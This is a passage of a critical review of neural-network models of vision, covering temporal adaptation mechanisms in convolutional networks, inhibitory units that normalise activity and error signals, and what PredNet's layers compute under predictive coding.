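*Improved sensory representations as a result of temporal adaptation* (Brands, Oz and colleagues, 2026) extended the task by varying how visible the object was. Participants saw noise for 1.5 seconds, a grey screen for 134 milliseconds and then a digit (3, 6, 8 or 9) in noise for half a second. The digit's contrast ranged from 50 to 90 per cent. In some trials the first noise pattern matched the second, in others it differed, and in a third group a blank replaced it.

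Brands and colleagues analysed data from 21 people. Adaptation made no difference to accuracy on the faintest digits, at contrasts of 50 and 60 per cent. At 70 per cent, adapting to either kind of noise helped, and at 80 and 90 per cent, people did best after adapting to the same noise. Brands and colleagues looked for a mechanism that would produce this pattern in a network.

The human benefit may not come from adaptation. A reviewer whose report eLife published with the study points out that, when the noise is the same and the gap is so short, the digit consists of exactly the pixels that change. People could find it by detecting change. A network could likewise find it by subtracting the first picture from the last. A same-noise benefit therefore shows that the network retains something about the first picture, but not in what form.

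Brands and colleagues trained small networks with three convolutional layers, each with additive suppression, lateral recurrence or a third mechanism, temporal divisive normalisation. An earlier conference paper, Brands, Oz and Groen, in *Divisive normalization captures perceptual and neural interaction effects*, gives the equations for the third:

r(t) = φ(L(t) · √(K − G(t − 1)) / σ)

G(t) = (1 − α) G(t − 1) + α r(t − 1)

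L is the unit's ordinary drive, with negative values set to zero. G is a running average of the unit's past responses. As G rises, the square root shrinks, and so does the response. K sets the maximum response the unit can sustain, and σ sets its sensitivity. A higher α makes G update faster, the reverse of its effect in additive suppression.

Additive suppression subtracts a fixed amount from the next drive a unit receives, while temporal divisive normalisation multiplies that drive by a fixed factor. In a unit that has fully adapted to a drive of 1, additive suppression with Vinken and colleagues' preset values subtracts 0.41, so a new drive of 0.3 produces no response. With K and σ both set to 1, temporal divisive normalisation multiplies the new drive by 0.62, so the unit still produces a response of 0.19.

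The name of this mechanism is misleading. G contains only the unit's own past, not a pool of other units, so the mechanism can't by itself produce cross-orientation suppression. Another of eLife's reviewers raised this problem and recommended a less ambiguous term. People who know divisive normalisation from neuroscience could easily assume that the mechanism makes units in these networks interact, which it doesn't.

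The equation doesn't guarantee adaptation either. Under a constant drive of 1, with K = 1 and σ = 1, the first response is 1 and later responses settle at 0.62. With K = 100 and σ = 10, the first response is also 1, but later responses settle at 0.995. Training could therefore leave the mechanism in place but almost inactive, as it could with the constant in ordinary divisive normalisation.

### Falling and rising activity

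Brands and colleagues first trained the networks on sequences of three pictures: adapter, blank and test. A baseline network with no memory did equally well after the same noise and after different noise, because it processed each picture separately. Networks with any of the three mechanisms did better after the same noise than after different noise. A simple classifier could also identify the digit more easily from the activity of their first layer after the same noise.

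The activity inside the networks was less alike. While the adapter was on, activity fell in the networks with additive suppression or temporal divisive normalisation, but rose in those with lateral recurrence. Although the recurrent networks were better at finding the digit, it would be wrong to say that they ignored the noise because their units responded less and less to it.

Brands and colleagues nonetheless found that all three kinds of network showed repetition suppression in their responses to the test picture. This fits the earlier result with doodles, where a recurrent network responded less to repeated than to unrepeated pictures while its overall activity went up. The response to the test picture is therefore a poor way to tell these mechanisms apart, and the time course of the response during the adapter is a much better one.

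Rising activity might help if some channels excite each other and thereby preserve the noise pattern through the blank, while negative weights from those channels subtract it elsewhere. Average activity would then rise even as the noise was being removed. This is a guess, and testing it would require analyzing the lateral weights or changing them experimentally.

The lateral mechanism also differs from the models that inspired it, in which adaptation changes the strength of the connections between units tuned to different orientations. In the trained networks, the lateral weights stay fixed throughout a trial, and only the activity passing through them changes. Lateral recurrence gives the network a general-purpose memory, which training can shape into adaptation in the biological sense or into something else.

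Three mechanisms produce the same kind of benefit, so this is a simple case of degeneracy, in which many internal solutions produce nearly the same behaviour. It also shows why a constrained mechanism is useful. A positive β leaves little doubt about the direction of the effect, whereas each layer's lateral weights form a 32 by 32 table of numbers with no obvious interpretation.

### From three steps to twenty-one

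With three-step sequences, the same noise helped the networks more with faint digits than with clear ones, whichever of the three mechanisms they used. Humans showed the opposite pattern.

People had looked at the adapter for 1.5 seconds, but the networks processed it only once. Brands and colleagues suspected that this gave adaptation too little time to build up. They trained new networks on sequences of up to 21 steps. The longest had 15 steps of the adapter, one blank and five of the test picture, which kept the three-to-one ratio of adapter to test in the human experiment.

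In the 21-step networks with additive suppression or temporal divisive normalisation, the benefit shrank for faint digits but not for clear ones, which made the networks' results more like people's. In those with lateral recurrence, a large benefit remained even for faint digits. Brands and colleagues conclude that mechanisms within single units best account for the human results.

However, the networks matched people better by becoming less accurate on faint digits, losing their advantage at low contrast. The two single-unit mechanisms also performed worse overall than lateral recurrence.

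That loss may come from adaptation building up over time, but it may also come from the test period. In a three-step sequence, the network receives the digit once and classifies it immediately. In a 21-step sequence, it receives the digit five times, and training uses only the answer at the last step. By then the units have been adapting to the digit for four steps, as well as to the noise. Additive suppression has only one α per layer, and no single value is likely to both keep the units adapted to the noise across the blank and avoid suppressing the digit. Lateral recurrence has far more freedom to treat the noise and the digit differently. If this is right, the human-like pattern comes partly from a limitation of additive suppression during the test, and the long adapter matters less than Brands and colleagues suppose. They could separate the two explanations by keeping the 15 adapter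 steps and showing the digit only once.

A ceiling effect also weakens the comparison. A network that classifies clear digits almost perfectly has little room to improve on them, so any benefit will look larger for faint digits, whatever the mechanism. One reviewer notes that the conditions with little sign of the human pattern were also those with accuracy closest to the ceiling. The same reviewer objects that the match between networks and people was judged from the plotted curves, and that these curves don't clearly rule out the human pattern for lateral recurrence.

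In the earlier conference paper, which used three-step sequences, Brands and colleagues had reported that temporal divisive normalisation captured the human pattern and that additive suppression and lateral recurrence did not. To get this result, they made K in the first layer depend on the digit's contrast, following a standard curve for how neural responses grow with contrast, so part of the match came from a rule they had added. In the later study, temporal divisive normalisation produced the wrong pattern at three steps, and at 21 steps additive suppression came close to the human pattern too. The contrast pattern seems to depend at least as much on trial length and hand-set rules as on which of the two single-unit mechanisms the network has.

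### Shifting the noise

Temporal divisive normalisation did have an advantage in another test. Brands and colleagues used the same noise in the adapter and the test picture, but shifted it sideways by a few pixels in the latter. The shift lowered accuracy with every mechanism. Longer training sequences made the networks with temporal divisive normalisation significantly more resistant to the shift, but had no significant effect on networks with the other two mechanisms.

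Brands and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because temporal divisive normalisation scales responses, while additive suppression subtracts from them. When the noise has moved, additive suppression subtracts the old pattern in the wrong places, which can erase weak responses to the digit. Scaling a response down leaves some of it intact, as in the example of the unit with a drive of 0.3. The explanation is plausible, but it would also predict some advantage for temporal divisive normalisation over additive suppression in short sequences, and it doesn't account for why longer sequences should help only one of them.

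The robustness measure is also a problem. Brands and colleagues divided each network's accuracy after a shift by its accuracy without one. A shift mainly removes the benefit of having seen the same noise before, so a network that gained little from adaptation loses little and scores as robust. Suppose two networks both reach 70 per cent accuracy after different noise, and the same noise raises one to 90 per cent and the other to 75. If a shift removes the whole benefit, the first keeps 78 per cent of its accuracy and the second keeps 93 per cent, although adaptation has failed completely in both. The networks with temporal divisive normalisation did benefit from the same noise, so this may not explain their result. Comparing accuracy after shifted noise with accuracy after different noise would show whether it does.

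### The values that training chose

Brands and colleagues trained the adaptation parameters in each layer together with the ordinary weights, using five random starts for each mechanism and sequence length. They published plots of the trained values of α and β for additive suppression, and of α, K and σ for temporal divisive normalisation, but not of the lateral weights. They based their argument for one mechanism over another on accuracy, how easily a classifier can identify the digit, and the activity of the units.

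Activity clearly fell during the adapter, which supports the limited claim that training had not left the single-unit mechanisms inactive, as K = 100 and σ = 10 would have done. Temporal divisive normalisation also had the most consistent time courses across starts, so its behaviour depends less on chance differences between training runs.

It doesn't show that the trained mechanisms adapt as the cortex does. Activity can fall at the right time but too fast or in the wrong layer, or it can recover too slowly. The 21-step networks, at least, can be compared with the cortex, because 15 steps represent 1.5 seconds, so each step lasts about 100 milliseconds. For example, an α of 0.96 in additive suppression would mean that the state takes about 1.7 seconds to halve after the input stops. Physiologists could check that figure against recordings, whereas an α from a three-step network has no clear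 equivalent in seconds.

*Recurrent network contributions to visual response dynamics in macaque IT* instead fits the adaptation parameters in the fifth layer of Vinken and colleagues' model directly to individual cells in the inferior temporal cortex. The researchers also stimulated cells there with light to test whether responses decline because each cell fatigues or because other cells suppress it. The parameters of trained networks could be compared with these fitted values, but a good fit to a cell's declining response would not by itself show whether the cell fatigues or its neighbours suppress it.

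## Inhibitory neurons trained to normalise activity

Brands and colleagues trained their adaptation mechanisms only to classify digits, so any adaptation was a by-product of that task. In *Inhibitory normalization of error signals improves learning in neural circuits*, Henha Eyono, Levenstein and colleagues (2026) instead gave a network's inhibitory units their own loss, which measures how far the network's activity is from a target mean and variance. The units learned to normalise the activity, but the network was less accurate than one with ordinary normalisation.

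### Separate excitatory and inhibitory units

A unit in an ordinary artificial network can have positive weights onto some units and negative weights onto others. Biological neurons largely follow Dale's principle, meaning that each either excites all its targets or inhibits them all. Imposing it on artificial networks usually impairs learning. *Learning to Live with Dale's Principle* (Cornford, Kalajdzievski and colleagues, 2021) overcame this problem in a network with separate populations of excitatory and inhibitory units, partly by choosing starting weights that make the inhibition centre and standardise the excitatory activity.

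Henha Eyono and colleagues used the same design. If h is the excitatory activity of the previous layer, the drive to the excitatory units is

z = W h − Q P h

and their output is z with negative values set to zero. W carries excitation directly from the previous layer, P drives the inhibitory units, and Q carries inhibition from them to the excitatory units. Each network had two hidden layers of 100 to 500 excitatory units, with a tenth as many inhibitory units. At the start of training, every inhibitory unit computes the layer's average excitation, so subtracting it gives z a mean of exactly zero.

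The task was to classify small greyscale pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, which has ten classes, with 60,000 pictures for training and 10,000 for testing. Henha Eyono and colleagues added a random constant between −ε and +ε to all the pixels of each picture, then clipped the values to between 0 and 1. They set ε to 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. When ε is 0.75, much of the detail can disappear, because a shift of +0.75 turns every pixel above 0.25 pure white.

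### Hard-coded layer normalisation

Layer normalisation is a standard component of modern networks, introduced by Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*. For each input separately, the program computes the mean μ and variance σ² of z across the n units of a layer, and replaces each value with

ẑᵢ = (zᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + c)

Here c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Ba and colleagues also gave each unit a trained gain and bias, which Henha Eyono and colleagues left out.

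Ba and colleagues originally justified layer normalisation by its effect on activity. When one layer's output changes, the inputs to the next layer tend to change together, which makes learning harder. They expected that fixing the mean and variance of these inputs would reduce this problem. They also showed that a network with layer normalisation is still affected by a constant added to all its inputs. Making every pixel brighter by Δ changes each unit's z by Δ times the sum of its weights, and layer normalisation removes only the part of this change shared by all units.

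Hard-coded layer normalisation improved the accuracy of the network with inhibitory units, especially for wider brightness ranges. With layer normalisation in place, removing the inhibitory units before training made no significant difference. Henha Eyono and colleagues concluded that inhibition contributed little to this task with layer normalisation, so the inhibitory units could do the normalising instead.

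### A separate loss for inhibition

They replaced the hard-coded step with two inhibitory populations, one that subtracts and one that divides:

z = (W h − Q P h) / √(S R h)

R and S play the same part in the dividing pathway as P and Q do in the subtracting one. The loss for all four sets of inhibitory weights was

L = (mean of z)² + (mean of z² − 1)²

which is zero when z has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Henha Eyono and colleagues print this loss with the rectified outputs in place of z, but non-negative numbers can't average 0 while their squares average 1. The targets make sense only for z, which is also what they tracked during training.

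Only the classification loss trained W, and only the normalisation loss trained the inhibitory weights. To keep the two losses separate, Henha Eyono and colleagues treated the inhibitory outputs as constants when computing the derivatives of the classification loss.

The inhibitory units receive input only from the previous layer, so they have to predict the mean and spread of the activity they normalise. They learned to bring both statistics close to their targets, whereas both were off target in networks without normalisation. Subtraction and division together worked better than subtraction alone.

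The separate loss probably helped to keep the units in this role. In *Training Deep Normalization-Free Spiking Neural Networks with Lateral Inhibition*, Liu, Ding and Yu (2025) trained a similar circuit, with units that communicate by all-or-nothing pulses, on the classification task alone. With the starting weights, the distribution of input currents had a single peak around zero, much as it would with normalisation. After training, the distribution in some layers had two peaks, one of them at a negative value, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the circuit no longer performs simple normalisation. This is suggestive, but a distribution with two peaks can still have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The mean and variance for individual inputs would be better evidence.

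The word "inhibitory" needs qualification in the study by Henha Eyono and colleagues because, as they acknowledge, the dividing pathway may violate Dale's principle. The method that set its starting weights can produce negative values.

Although activity was normalised, accuracy remained lower than with hard-coded layer normalisation. The abstract makes the stronger claim that normalising activity alone does not improve learning. The plot compares the inhibitory version only with layer normalisation, so it does not rule out a small gain over no normalisation.

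### Similar activity, different weight updates

To find out what was missing, Henha Eyono and colleagues compared the network with one that had hard-coded layer normalisation and no inhibitory units, using the widest brightness range. They measured the cosine similarity between corresponding lists of numbers a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

This is 1 when the lists are proportional with a positive factor, and 0 when they are at right angles. The two networks' outputs were very similar, but their weight updates were poorly aligned.

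Part of that contrast comes from the measure. Rectified outputs are never negative, so even two unrelated layers would have a similarity of about 0.32 if their values before rectification were normally distributed around zero, while unrelated weight updates would score about 0. The methods section also defines gradient alignment differently from the results, as a comparison between the gradients of the normalisation loss and the classification loss. The alignment scores are useful evidence, but changing the updates and measuring accuracy is a stronger test.

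Xu, Sun and colleagues (2019) had already found evidence that the updates matter. In *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization*, they tested a variant called DetachNorm, which computes the same ẑ as layer normalisation but treats μ and σ as constants when computing derivatives. It therefore normalises activity identically and changes only what the network learns from its errors. DetachNorm did worse than layer normalisation on six of eight datasets. In English–Vietnamese translation, it scored 27.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 31.6 for layer normalisation and 28.4 for no normalisation.

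Treating the inhibitory outputs as constants has much the same effect as DetachNorm, but backpropagating through them would not fully solve the problem. With layer normalisation, strengthening a weight onto one unit raises μ and therefore lowers ẑ in all the others, and the derivative includes this effect. The inhibitory network has no direct counterpart to μ. Its inhibition depends on the previous layer through separate weights, so strengthening an excitatory weight does not change the inhibition in that layer until the inhibitory weights change.

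### Scaling, centring and decorrelating errors

Let δᵢ be the derivative of the classification loss with respect to the normalised activity ẑᵢ. Researchers call it the unit's error signal. Gradient descent tends to lower a unit's activity when δᵢ is positive and raise it when δᵢ is negative. To update the weights in a network with layer normalisation, the program needs the derivative with respect to z, which is

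δ̂ᵢ = [ δᵢ − (1/n) Σⱼ δⱼ − (ẑᵢ/n) Σⱼ δⱼ ẑⱼ ] / √(σ² + c)

The division scales the errors, and subtracting their mean centres them. The last term in the brackets, which Henha Eyono and colleagues call decorrelation, removes the part of the error proportional to the pattern of normalised activity.

These corrections follow from how ẑ depends on z under layer normalisation. Adding the same amount to every z leaves ẑ unchanged, so an error that would shift all units equally has no effect on the loss, and centring removes it. Stretching z around its mean also leaves ẑ unchanged (apart from the tiny effect of c), and decorrelation removes the corresponding error. Scaling is needed because a given change in z has less effect on ẑ when activity is more widely spread.

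For example, take three units with activities 1, 2 and 3 and errors 4, 1 and 1. The mean activity is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.82.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity z | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Normalised activity ẑ | −1.22 | 0 | 1.22 |
| Original error δ | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| After centring | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| After centring and decorrelating | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| After all three operations | 0.61 | −1.22 | 0.61 |

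Centring subtracts the mean error, 2. For decorrelation, the program averages the products of δ and ẑ, which gives −1.22. It multiplies this average by each ẑ to get 1.5, 0 and −1.5, then subtracts these values. The final errors add up to zero, and so do their products with ẑ.

Centring reverses the effect of unit 2's error, so that it raises the unit's activity instead of lowering it. Henha Eyono and colleagues noticed such sign changes but do not explain why they improve learning.

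One plausible reason is that the original errors make changes to the excitatory and inhibitory weights counteract each other. In the example, the original errors lower all three units, which moves the mean below its target, and the inhibitory weights then have to change to bring it back. Centred errors change the units relative to one another and leave the mean roughly unchanged. Measuring how far the mean moves after each excitatory update would test this explanation.

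### Centring almost restores the accuracy

Henha Eyono and colleagues next applied the full formula to the error signals in the inhibitory network, while inhibition continued to normalise the activity. The weight updates became much better aligned with those of layer normalisation, and the two networks were equally accurate across all four brightness ranges, although their outputs still differed somewhat. Because the experiment changed the error signals directly, these results are strong evidence that the error signals were the missing part.

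They then tried each of the three operations alone. For each condition, they trained networks with 30 random combinations of layer width and learning rates, for 50 passes through the training pictures, and reported results for the narrowest and widest brightness ranges. Centring alone was about as accurate as layer normalisation, while scaling alone and decorrelation alone did significantly worse. Scaling may have added little because dividing z by the inhibitory signal already divides the errors by the same amount.

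The Mann–Whitney U test ranks the accuracies from two groups together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. For centring versus layer normalisation, it gave p = 0.46 with no brightness shift and p = 0.61 with the widest range. A p-value of 0.46 means that, if the two methods did not differ, a gap at least as large as the observed one would still occur 46 per cent of the time. Neither p-value shows that the methods are equally good.

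The test could easily have missed a modest difference. If every run from one method is compared with every run from the other, with 30 runs each, one method must be more accurate in about 65 per cent of the pairs to reach significance at the 5 per cent level. The reported p-values correspond to about 56 and 54 per cent. Learning rates also varied widely between runs, which spread out the accuracies within each group. Comparing each run with the one that had the same settings would be more sensitive. To support a claim of equivalence, Henha Eyono and colleagues would also need to choose the largest difference they consider unimportant and show that the real difference is probably smaller.

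The importance of centring may be specific to this kind of network. When Xu and colleagues removed only the derivative of the mean, which does the centring, from their twelve-layer translation networks, BLEU changed by at most 0.3. Removing only the derivative of the variance, which produces the decorrelation term, lowered BLEU by 1.3 and 1.8 on two datasets and made training fail on the third.

Henha Eyono and colleagues suggest that centring mattered in their task because a brightness shift mainly changes the mean. That can't be the whole reason, since centring was also critical without a shift. The positive excitatory weights may be another reason. Each unit's error is a weighted sum of errors from the next layer, so if those errors don't cancel out, positive weights tend to give every unit an error of the same sign. The translation networks had weights of both signs, which would produce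 less of this shared error.

### The intended role and the wrong explanation

Unlike Parametric PerceptNet's flattened layer, which lost its intended role in training, the inhibitory units kept theirs, as measurements of the activity confirm. But normalising activity did not improve learning as layer normalisation does, contrary to expectation. Someone who found the mean and variance on target and concluded that this was why layer normalisation helps would describe the component correctly but be wrong about the cause of the benefit. Henha Eyono and colleagues found the mistake by comparing accuracy with that of hard-coded normalisation and then tracing the difference to the updates.

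The experiments do not show that normalising activity is useless. Every network with centred errors also had normalised activity, so the two may work only in combination. Testing a network with centred errors but unnormalised activity would show whether the inhibitory units' original function contributes anything.

### Lateral inhibition of error signals

Henha Eyono and colleagues found that centring was the important operation, so they asked whether an inhibitory unit could perform it. They added one unit to compute a weighted average of the errors of all the excitatory units in a layer, and subtracted this average from every error. The weights were random, positive and fixed, and added up to 1. In the three-unit example, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give a weighted average of 2.5 instead of the true mean of 2.

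Henha Eyono and colleagues proved that the pooled value converges to the mean as the number of units grows, provided that the errors are bounded and the random weights are independent of them. If the program draws the weights from an exponential distribution and then rescales them, the pooled value typically differs from the mean by about 10 per cent of the errors' standard deviation with 100 units, and 4.5 per cent with 500.

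The network with this lateral inhibition was about as accurate as the one with layer normalisation. However, the reported p-values (0.4641 and 0.6099) are identical to those for explicit centring. Two different experiments would rarely give the same values to four decimal places, so one pair may be a copying error. The plotted accuracies still suggest that approximate centring works, but the statistical comparison needs checking.

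The mechanism is speculative as a model of the brain. It assumes that each neuron already receives an error signal from the next layer, and that an inhibitory unit can pool positive and negative errors linearly. Henha Eyono and colleagues describe it as a high-level hypothesis about an algorithm, not a proposed physiological mechanism. They also caution that they haven't tested whether centring is enough on other tasks. Natural images vary in contrast as well as brightness, so inhibition might also need to correct the variance.

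## Predictive coding in PredNet

Henha Eyono and colleagues gave their inhibitory units a separate loss, which probably helped keep them in their intended role. PredNet, a video-prediction network from 2016, has units in every layer that are meant to predict that layer's input. Its most accurate version has a loss for the lowest layer only, so training never directly rewards the higher layers for predicting anything.

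### Errors up, predictions down

Predictive coding is a theory of the cortex in which each area uses an internal model to predict the activity of the area below it. The lower area compares the prediction with its actual input and sends the difference, called the prediction error, back up to correct the model. Prediction errors should therefore be small when the input is predictable.

Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed an influential version of predictive coding in 1999 to explain why a V1 cell's response depends on what surrounds its receptive field. For example, some cells respond much less to a long bar than to a short one, an effect called end-stopping. *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function* (2021) attributes end-stopping to the minimising of prediction errors. Long edges are common in natural scenes, so a higher area can predict the middle of a long bar from its ends, and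 little error remains.

Predictive coding has been influential in neuroscience. According to *A quantitative model reveals a frequency ordering of prediction and prediction-error signals*, though, some of its core claims still lacked direct evidence in 2022.

### One frame through the network

Lotter, Kreiman and Cox (2016), in *Deep Predictive Coding Networks for Video Prediction and Unsupervised Learning*, built PredNet to predict the next frame of a video. Each layer l has four kinds of unit:

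- Representation units R hold the layer's memory of the video so far.
- Prediction units Â use R to predict the layer's input.
- Target units A hold the actual input.
- Error units E hold the difference between A and Â.

When a frame arrives at time t, the program first works from the top layer down, updating the representation units:

Rₗ(t) = ConvLSTM(Eₗ(t−1), Rₗ(t−1), Rₗ₊₁(t))

A ConvLSTM is a convolutional layer with a memory and trained gates that control how much of that memory it keeps. In each PredNet layer, the ConvLSTM receives the layer's previous errors, its own previous state and the new state of the layer above, enlarged to match.

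The program then works from the bottom up. In each layer it computes the prediction, the errors and the next layer's target:

Âₗ = φ(conv(Rₗ))

Eₗ = [φ(Aₗ − Âₗ), φ(Âₗ − Aₗ)]

Aₗ₊₁ = pool(φ(conv(Eₗ)))

As in the adaptation equations, φ replaces negative values with zero. "Conv" is a convolution with trained weights, and "pool" keeps only the largest value in each small block. In the lowest layer, A₀ is the frame. If a pixel has the value 0.7 and the prediction is 0.5, one error unit responds with 0.2 and the other with 0. If the prediction is 0.9, the responses are 0 and 0.2.

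R and E start at zero, so the first prediction is a uniform field. The second is usually a blurry copy of the first frame, because the network has no information about motion yet.

### Two training losses

The loss is a weighted sum of the activity of the error units:

L = Σₜ λₜ Σₗ (λₗ / nₗ) Σ Eₗ(t)

where nₗ is the number of error units in layer l, and λₜ is zero for the first frame and one afterwards. The weights λₗ determine which layers count. In the lowest-layer version, λ₀ is 1 and the rest are 0. In the all-layer version, λ₀ is 1 and the rest are 0.1.

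Lotter and colleagues tested PredNet on computer-generated rotating faces and on videos filmed from a car. For the car videos, they trained it on about 41,000 frames from a German city and tested it on footage from Los Angeles. They also trained a control network that passes the targets A, rather than the errors, up to the next layer.

| Version | Faces: squared error | Faces: SSIM | Car: squared error | Car: SSIM |
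|---|---|---|---|---|
| PredNet, lowest-layer loss | 0.0152 | 0.937 | 0.00313 | 0.884 |
| PredNet, all-layer loss | 0.0157 | 0.921 | 0.00333 | 0.875 |
| Control without error passing | 0.0180 | 0.907 | 0.00367 | 0.865 |
| Copy of the last frame | 0.125 | 0.631 | 0.00795 | 0.762 |

The lowest-layer loss gave slightly better predictions on both datasets. Weighting all layers equally made predictions on the faces considerably worse. The all-layer version was better at recognising a face from a new angle, as one might hope from the theory, but worse at estimating the car's steering angle.

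### What the lowest-layer loss leaves free

With the lowest-layer loss, the weights that produce Â₁ affect the loss only through E₁, which changes the representation units at the next frame and thereby the predicted pixels. Gradient descent therefore adjusts these weights to make E₁ useful for predicting pixels, whether or not Â₁ resembles A₁.

For example, suppose a target unit in layer 1 has the value 2. A prediction of 2 gives errors of (0, 0), as in successful predictive coding. A prediction of 0 gives (2, 0), which passes the target on unchanged, and a prediction of 5 gives (0, 3). R₁ receives these errors along with its previous state, from which the network computed the prediction. In principle, R₁ can recover the target in all three cases by adding the first error to the prediction and subtracting the second. The layer can therefore supply its memory with information about the target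 without predicting it accurately.

The size of the errors in higher layers is also arbitrary. If we multiply the weights and constants that produce A₁ and Â₁ by 10, E₁ becomes ten times as large. If we also divide the weights applied to E₁ by 10, every predicted pixel stays the same. The size of such a layer's errors therefore doesn't show how well it predicts.

This is a problem for the all-layer loss too. Scaling the layer's activity by 0.01 cuts its contribution to the loss a hundredfold without improving its predictions. Gradient descent may not shrink the activity much in practice, but nothing in the loss prevents it. A fairer measure would divide the total error by the total target activity, which cancels the arbitrary scale. A layer that always predicts zero would score 1, and a layer that predicts well should score far below that.

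Lotter and colleagues acknowledged that subtraction in the higher layers is "essentially unconstrained and learnable" when the loss includes only the lowest layer's error. To test whether it helped anyway, they trained a network that passes errors up from the lowest layer but activity without subtraction from the layers above. Its squared error on the car videos was 0.00341, compared with 0.00313 for PredNet. The subtraction in the higher layers therefore probably helps, but it may not help by predicting. A unit that computes φ(A − Â) can also work as an ordinary unit whose threshold, Â, depends on recent input, and such a threshold might help even if it does not predict A.

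### Rane and colleagues' review

*PredNet and Predictive Coding*, a critical review (Rane, Szügyi et al., 2019, revised 2020), examined what PredNet's layers do after training. It used Something-something, a dataset of 220,000 short videos in 174 action classes. The classes are hard to tell apart from a single frame, since they include both "putting something on a table" and "pretending to put something on a table".

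They trained ten versions of PredNet with four to seven layers, different image sizes and frame rates of 3, 6 or 12 frames per second. Eight were trained with the lowest-layer loss and two with the all-layer loss. They averaged each layer's activity over channels to make pictures of its state, and plotted the mean activity of its error and representation units over a video.

Rane and colleagues found that the mean error grew from the lower layers to the higher ones in every video they visualised. They regard this as contrary to predictive coding, in which each level should explain away part of the signal and leave less error for the next. However, the scale of the errors is arbitrary under the lowest-layer loss, so the growth is weak evidence against predictive coding in PredNet.

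They also confirmed that the lowest-layer loss gives better video predictions, and argued that a faithful implementation should instead benefit from minimising errors in every layer. This doesn't follow either. Their measures compare predicted frames with real ones, and the lowest-layer loss trains the network to make these match. A network could do predictive coding in every layer and still predict pixels slightly less accurately.

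Rane and colleagues' most convincing observation is that the lowest layer's representation units were more active on average than those in the higher layers, and that their activity followed a different course over time. They suggest that PredNet with the lowest-layer loss works as two modules. The lowest layer would generate the next frame, and the higher layers would form one deep network that turns the pixel errors into context for the lowest layer. This interpretation fits what the loss does and does not constrain, but plots of average activity can't establish it.

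PredNet's higher layers contribute to its predictions. Deeper networks predicted better, and they predicted the movement of objects, instead of blurring them, only when units in the top layer could receive input from the whole frame. A reader of PredNet's diagram would be right to conclude that the higher layers matter, but could still be wrong about what they compute.

Rane and colleagues also describe how the predictions fail. When nothing appears to move between the last two frames, PredNet copies the last frame. It extends smooth motion in the same direction, and when several outcomes are possible, it blurs the moving region, which keeps the average error low. When it had to continue a video from its own predictions, it went back to copying the last frame after two steps.

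To test whether the top layer had learned anything useful about actions, they added a unit that classified the video and fed its output back into the predictions. They trained the network on prediction and classification together.

| Network | Correct class ranked first | Correct class in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset creators' baseline | 11.5% | 30.0% |
| PredNet with classifier | 28.2% | 57.0% |
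| Best published result at the time | 51.38% | – |

Modifying the classifier or its loss changed the accuracy by no more than 0.6 percentage points, and giving classification more weight made the video predictions worse. On a simpler synthetic task with moving digits, however, the added label reduced the mean absolute error by about 4 per cent. These results show that PredNet's features were of limited use for recognising actions. They aren't direct evidence about whether its higher layers do predictive coding, since a layer could predict its input perfectly and still discard what distinguishes one action from another.

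### Matches with neurons and illusions

Researchers have found that PredNet resembles the brain in several ways. Its designers reported in *A neural network trained to predict future video frames mimics critical properties* (2018) that a PredNet trained on natural videos reproduced effects ranging from single-neuron responses to visual illusions. For example, PredNet's units, like many cells in visual cortex, respond strongly when a picture appears and then more weakly. According to *Hierarchical Predictive Coding Models in a Deep-Learning Framework* (2020), the match with cells in V2, the area after V1, holds for the average over a layer but not for individual units.

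PredNet's designers claim only that it is sufficient to produce these effects, not that the brain needs the same architecture. But PredNet can produce an effect without its higher layers predicting anything. Each higher layer gets its input from the errors of the layer below. Once the lowest layer has predicted a still picture, its errors fade, and so does the input to every layer above. The higher layers would therefore respond less even if their own predictions were always zero. Setting those predictions to zero in a trained network would show how much they contribute to the effect.

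The evidence from illusions is less secure. In the rotating snakes illusion, a still pattern of coloured rings appears to turn, and PredNet predicted motion in the same direction. *Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images* (Kobayashi, Kitaoka and colleagues, 2022) extended the test to 1,500 pictures and reported that the networks clearly separated a group of illusions from the rest. But *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks* (Kirubeswaran and Storrs, 2023) found that the effect varied between trained copies of the network and did not consistently match human and physiological data.

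Kojima, Suzuki and Yamashita (2026), in *Perceptual distortions in PredNet and quantification of top-down/bottom-up flow*, offer the simpler explanation that blurring a picture can be enough to produce apparent motion. If they are right, the illusion reflects the same tendency to blur that Rane and colleagues observed, and is little evidence about human vision.

Researchers have also used PredNet to model temporal adaptation. Its units have no built-in adaptation, as *Adaptation optimizes sensory encoding for future stimuli* points out, so any adaptation has to come from interactions between them. *Deep predictive coding networks partly capture neural signatures of short-term temporal adaptation* (2025) reports that PredNet's adaptation only partly matches that of human visual cortex.

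### Tests from 2025 and 2026

PredNet is a decade old and its scores are mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use it to test predictive coding. Kojima and colleagues retrained a four-layer version on first-person video, weighting the top layer's error by 0, 1 or 100. Errors again did not fall consistently from layer to layer, though the team cautions that pooling and non-linear steps make the errors' sizes hard to compare.

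They also measured how strongly the predicted frame depended statistically on the signal coming down from layer 1. In networks whose memory they reset regularly during training, this dependence was greater with a weight of 1 or 100 than with 0, while dependence on the errors from below did not differ. The choice of loss therefore seems to change how the same architecture uses its top-down connections. However, the measure is a kind of correlation and doesn't show how well the top layer predicts its own input.

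Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig (2026), in *Local learning is all you need*, list six requirements for predictive coding:

- a hierarchy that repeats the same task at each level
- a part that generates predictions
- learning driven by prediction errors
- distinct populations for predictions and errors
- learning rules that are local to each level
- probabilistic predictions

They credit PredNet with the first four. That fairly describes the architecture, but when the network is trained with the lowest-layer loss, only errors in predicting pixels drive learning, and the higher levels have no prediction task of their own.

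They retrained PredNet on the same videos as their own Predictive Brain Networks and compared both with human brain responses to 515 photographs. All five trained versions of their network matched the brain responses better than PredNet did in all seven visual regions. An untrained version of their network did not differ significantly from PredNet in any region. This is a poor result for PredNet, though an untrained PredNet would have been a better control for measuring the effect of its training.

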